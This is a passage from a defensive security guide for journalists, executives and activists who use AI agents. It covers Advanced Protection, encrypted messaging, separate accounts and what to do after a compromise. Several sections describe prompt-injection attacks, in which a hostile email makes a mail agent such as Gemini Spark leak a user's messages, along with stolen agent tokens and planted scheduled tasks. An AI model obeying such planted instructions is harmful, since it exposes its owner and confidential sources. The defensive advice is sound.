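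Passkeys also depend on the security of any backup that contains them. Google's *Common questions with Advanced Protection Program* warns that an iPhone's iCloud backup can include passkeys, and that restoring that backup to a new phone signs the phone in to the Google account. An attacker who gets into the iCloud account might therefore reach the Gmail account without touching the key. Google recommends protecting the iCloud account with security keys as well.

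### Advanced Protection and outside apps

Google's Advanced Protection Program is free and requires a passkey or security key. Its limits on outside apps are at least as important for someone who uses an AI agent, because only apps that Google describes as verified can access sensitive data such as Gmail and Drive. Enrolling also cancels any existing app-specific passwords, which matters to anyone tricked the way Giles was.

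Google's *Protect users with the Advanced Protection Program* describes a stricter rule for work accounts. The program blocks any app that requests high-risk access unless an administrator has approved it or it is one of a few exceptions. The exceptions are Google's own apps, Apple's iOS apps, Apple Mail on the Mac and the mail program Thunderbird. Google's reason for the rule is that people "can be tricked into giving high-risk access to apps".

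Superhuman's *Google Advanced Protection (GAP)* says the company's email app doesn't work with personal Gmail accounts in the program, and works with business accounts only if an administrator allows it. Monaco's *Error*, a help page for another product that connects to a mailbox, tells customers to either turn Advanced Protection off or connect a different mailbox. A person at risk should connect a different mailbox or do without the product.

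An agent from an outside company would need the same kind of access, so Advanced Protection may well block it. This is why the program is rated "some" against planted instructions and stolen tokens. If the agent can't read the mailbox, a hostile email there can't influence it, and there is no token for that mailbox to steal. But the program allows verified or approved agents, and planted instructions work on them just as they would without the program.

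The limits on outside apps also don't cover Google's own agent, Gemini Spark. Spark can search, summarise, forward and reply to Gmail messages, according to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*. Google designed Spark to ask for confirmation before it sends anything, but warns that planted instructions could still make it send a user's emails to an outside service. Someone who enrols in Advanced Protection to keep agents out of their mail should also check that Spark is off.

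Browser agents are another gap. Auto browse works on pages open in the user's browser, so it may be able to read Gmail there without a separate connection to the account. Blocking outside apps doesn't help if the user lets an agent use a browser that is signed in to their accounts.

The program's protection against deception covers only the Google account. It would have stopped the attack on Giles, but it couldn't have stopped Coyier from approving an application on X, or a WhatsApp user from linking an attacker's device. The program does little against spyware. Google scans enrolled users' mail and downloads more thoroughly, but a zero-click attack through a messaging app involves neither.

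### Encrypted and disappearing messages

End-to-end encryption still protects messages from anyone who gets into the network that carries them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote its *Mobile Communications Best Practice Guidance* (2024) after hackers connected with the Chinese government broke into telephone companies, stole customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a small number of highly targeted people. CISA released a second version on 24 November 2025, according to Captain Compliance's *CISA's Fresh Mobile Security Playbook*.

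Attackers have responded by going after individual accounts. FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026) describes Russian intelligence officers who pose as a messaging app's support service and ask for verification codes, PINs and, more recently, the key to the victim's message backup. With the backup key, they can read old messages and take over the account. They do this without breaking the encryption. The Hacker News' *CISA warns of active spyware campaigns* (2025) reports that Russia-aligned groups have also abused Signal's feature for linking a second device. Encrypted messaging therefore does little to protect someone who has been tricked into granting access.

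End-to-end encryption helps against attacks on an agent, provided the agent can't read the messages. If a reporter and a source talk on Signal instead of by email, instructions planted in the reporter's mailbox can't make a mail agent reveal the conversation, and someone who steals the agent's mail token can't read it either. This protection ends if the owner lets an agent read notifications or the screen, and it doesn't stop spyware, which can read whatever the owner can.

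Disappearing messages get "some" in every column because an intruder can't steal messages that have already been deleted. The NCSC's April notice recommends them on personal accounts for this reason, but reminds readers of any duty to keep records, which many officials have. The timer doesn't stop spyware from copying messages as they arrive, and it can't delete an attacker's copy of a backup.

An agent's memory can also keep a summary of a disappearing message after the message is deleted, and the other person in the chat can't see or delete that summary. Anyone who relies on disappearing messages should keep agents out of those chats, because even with memory turned off, a copy may remain in the agent's conversation history.

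### Separate accounts, separate devices and a phone call

Separating accounts is the strongest established protection against planted instructions because it works even if the agent doesn't recognise an attack. An agent that can read only a public tips address can't reveal what is in the reporter's private mailbox, and a thief who steals the agent's token can't read that mailbox either.

Freedom of the Press Foundation has recommended this kind of separation. In November 2025, its *AI browsers present a security challenge* advised journalists to avoid AI browsers or use them very little, and not to give any they did use access to their email, password manager or calendar. A month later, its *Chrome prepares to deploy AI ‘agents’* suggested keeping Chrome's agent features in a separate browser profile.

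A separate profile keeps the agent away from the logins in the owner's main profile, but both profiles are on the same computer, and malware on it might copy files from both. An infostealer took the configuration and memory of one owner's OpenClaw agent. A second computer gives better protection, and a cheap one may be enough if the agent's model runs on a company's servers.

Separating accounts and devices protects less against a determined person than against software. Giles's attackers persuaded him to send them codes for several accounts, and the FBI took Hannah Natanson's laptops, phone and other devices in one search. Owners also undo the separation by forwarding mail, reusing a password or making one account the recovery address for another.

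Checking a message through a second channel works against deception because the attacker usually controls only one. *General AI security for everyday users*, from the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, recommends phoning the organisation on a number the recipient already knows, since a number in the suspicious message might belong to the attacker. If Giles had phoned the State Department, he would probably have learned that it had no such official.

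A phone call to confirm a request can expose a false instruction in an agent's summary, such as new bank details for a supplier. It doesn't help when the agent leaks data silently, because the owner sees nothing to check. After a token theft, a contact who phones before answering an odd request may avoid being deceived, but the thief can go on reading the mailbox. A call also doesn't help when someone steals a password from another website or infects a phone without the owner clicking anything.

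### Spyware and legal demands

No protection is strong against spyware. Lockdown Mode is the obvious choice for an iPhone owner who may face Pegasus because it removes some of the features that zero-click attacks rely on, but there is too little public evidence to rate it higher. A second phone helps only if the owner keeps sensitive conversations on it and gives its number to very few people.

Android phones have a separate setting, also called Advanced Protection. In Android 17, it removes access to the accessibility service from every app that isn't labelled as an accessibility tool. Disabled people use these tools to have the screen read aloud or to press buttons, but a malicious app with the same access could read messages. The restriction could also stop a legitimate agent from using the service to operate other apps. The setting also includes Intrusion Logging, which Google developed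 with Amnesty International, Reporters Without Borders and others. It keeps records that investigators can examine if the owner suspects an attack. Such records are often missing when an agent misbehaves.

Legal demands are difficult because a court can order a company to hand over whatever it has, so the useful protections are those that leave less to hand over. A messaging company can't supply the text of messages it can't decrypt, and nobody can supply a chat that has disappeared from every device and backup. Lockdown Mode is rated "some" only because of Natanson's seized iPhone, and it has no effect on a warrant served on an AI company. Storing an agent's memory on a separate computer may keep it away from that company, but a search warrant can cover that computer too.

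### Advice for people at risk

Official advice for people at risk and official advice on agents are mostly in different documents. The NCSC's 2024 leaflet for high-risk individuals doesn't mention agents, and neither does its April 2026 notice on messaging apps or the notice that the FBI and CISA published that June. The April notice advises people to check regularly which devices are linked to their accounts. Someone with an agent should check the list of connected apps at the same time.

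The agencies' guidance on AI agents is written for organisations rather than for individuals at risk. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* for government, critical infrastructure and industry. Digital Watch Observatory's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* lists CISA and the UK's NCSC among the co-authors, so the agencies that advise people at risk do know about the problem. In August, the NCSC published interim advice for organisations, with formal guidance still to come. It recommends isolated environments, human oversight and tightly controlled access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

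Two government bodies address individuals. After an agent interfered with a gym's bookings in August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) told people to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, to avoid giving them broad access, and to review and approve the agents' actions. It promised more guidance for individuals. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends read-only access where possible, explicit approval before an agent sends external email, and limits on how long it keeps memories. Neither body discusses people whom an attacker has singled out. But the Australian advice rules out connecting an agent to the main mailbox of a reporter with confidential sources.

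Freedom of the Press Foundation comes closest to covering both subjects. In July 2026, it urged journalists to isolate what AI tools can reach and to set a policy on what may be connected to them. Its *Fooling a chatbot into breaking its rules is easier than you think* applies this advice to freelancers as well as newsrooms. Martin Shelton, who wrote it, doesn't want to go back to spending four hours transcribing a one-hour interview by hand, but he would never put some sensitive conversations into these tools and may process those offline. This seems a better model than a general ban because the decision depends on the material rather than the product.

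### The reporter's three permissions

The reporter who lets an agent read email, send chat messages and post publicly could keep much of the benefit with far less access.

Posting is the easiest permission to withhold. Publishing the agent's drafts by hand costs the reporter perhaps a minute per post.

The agent should also lose permission to send chat messages. It can suggest a reply to text that the reporter pastes in, so it never needs to open the chat app or its notifications. The reporter should paste in only messages that aren't sensitive, because an AI company may keep the text. If the newsroom wants an agent to arrange interviews, it can give the agent its own clearly labelled account with no access to the reporter's conversations.

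The reporter can route the public tips address to a separate account that the agent can read but not send from. The agent shouldn't be able to open links or load pictures while it reads. Sources who write to that address are still exposed to the AI company and to flaws in the product, so the tips page should offer another way to reach the reporter. Once a source has made contact, the conversation can move to Signal.

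The tips mailbox shouldn't be the recovery address for any other account, because an attacker who reads it through the agent could reset that account's password. The reporter's main account should have no agent and no connection to the tips mailbox. The reporter can enrol it in Advanced Protection, keep a spare security key somewhere safe, and open it in a browser profile where no AI agent is active.

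An executive may find this harder, since most of the work an assistant could do is in the main mailbox. The company can instead let the agent search only chosen folders, leaving out board papers, legal advice and personnel matters. An activist group can follow the reporter's plan, but the plan has to cover everyone in a shared chat, because one member's agent could expose the rest.

### After a suspected compromise

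The owner should start on a device that the attacker probably doesn't control. If the phone has spyware on it, whoever runs the spyware can see each new password as the owner types it. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to plan for containment, replacing tokens, reviewing access and telling those affected. One person can do much the same:

1. **Revoke the agent's access.** The owner removes the agent in the settings of each connected account, signs out all other sessions and then changes the passwords. An agent with its own browser may also have saved logins. Gemini Spark's remote browser, for example, keeps cookies containing sign-in details, and turning Spark off deletes them. Anyone who has given away a messaging backup key needs to generate a new one, because the FBI and CISA warn that the old key stays valid even if the victim opens a new account with the same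 phone number.
2. **Save the evidence.** Screenshots of the agent's log, its recent tasks and any suspicious message should go somewhere the agent can't reach. NPSA's *How could you be targeted online*, from the UK's National Protective Security Authority, also advises collecting evidence such as screenshots.
3. **Inspect the agent's memory and schedules.** The owner copies any note they don't recognise and then deletes it. Scheduled tasks need the same check. Spark pauses its schedules when the owner turns it off and resumes them automatically when the owner turns it back on, so a task that an attacker had planted there might start again.
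4. **Warn contacts.** People need to know what the agent could read, since when, and which recent messages may be false. The warning should go through a channel the agent never had access to. A reporter should contact confidential sources one at a time, since a group message would reveal them to each other.
5. **Call for help.** Freedom of the Press Foundation assists journalists with digital security, and the SHARE Foundation helped the people in Serbia who had received spyware warnings. In the United States, victims can report an attack to the FBI or to CISA, which has an operations centre that is open day and night. The NCSC tells people to inform their employer's IT staff even if the attack happened on a personal device. An activist who suspects their own government should go to an independent group first.

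The owner shouldn't reconnect the agent just because the passwords are new. If nobody can find out how the attacker got in, it is safer to start with an empty memory, a new account and fewer permissions than before.
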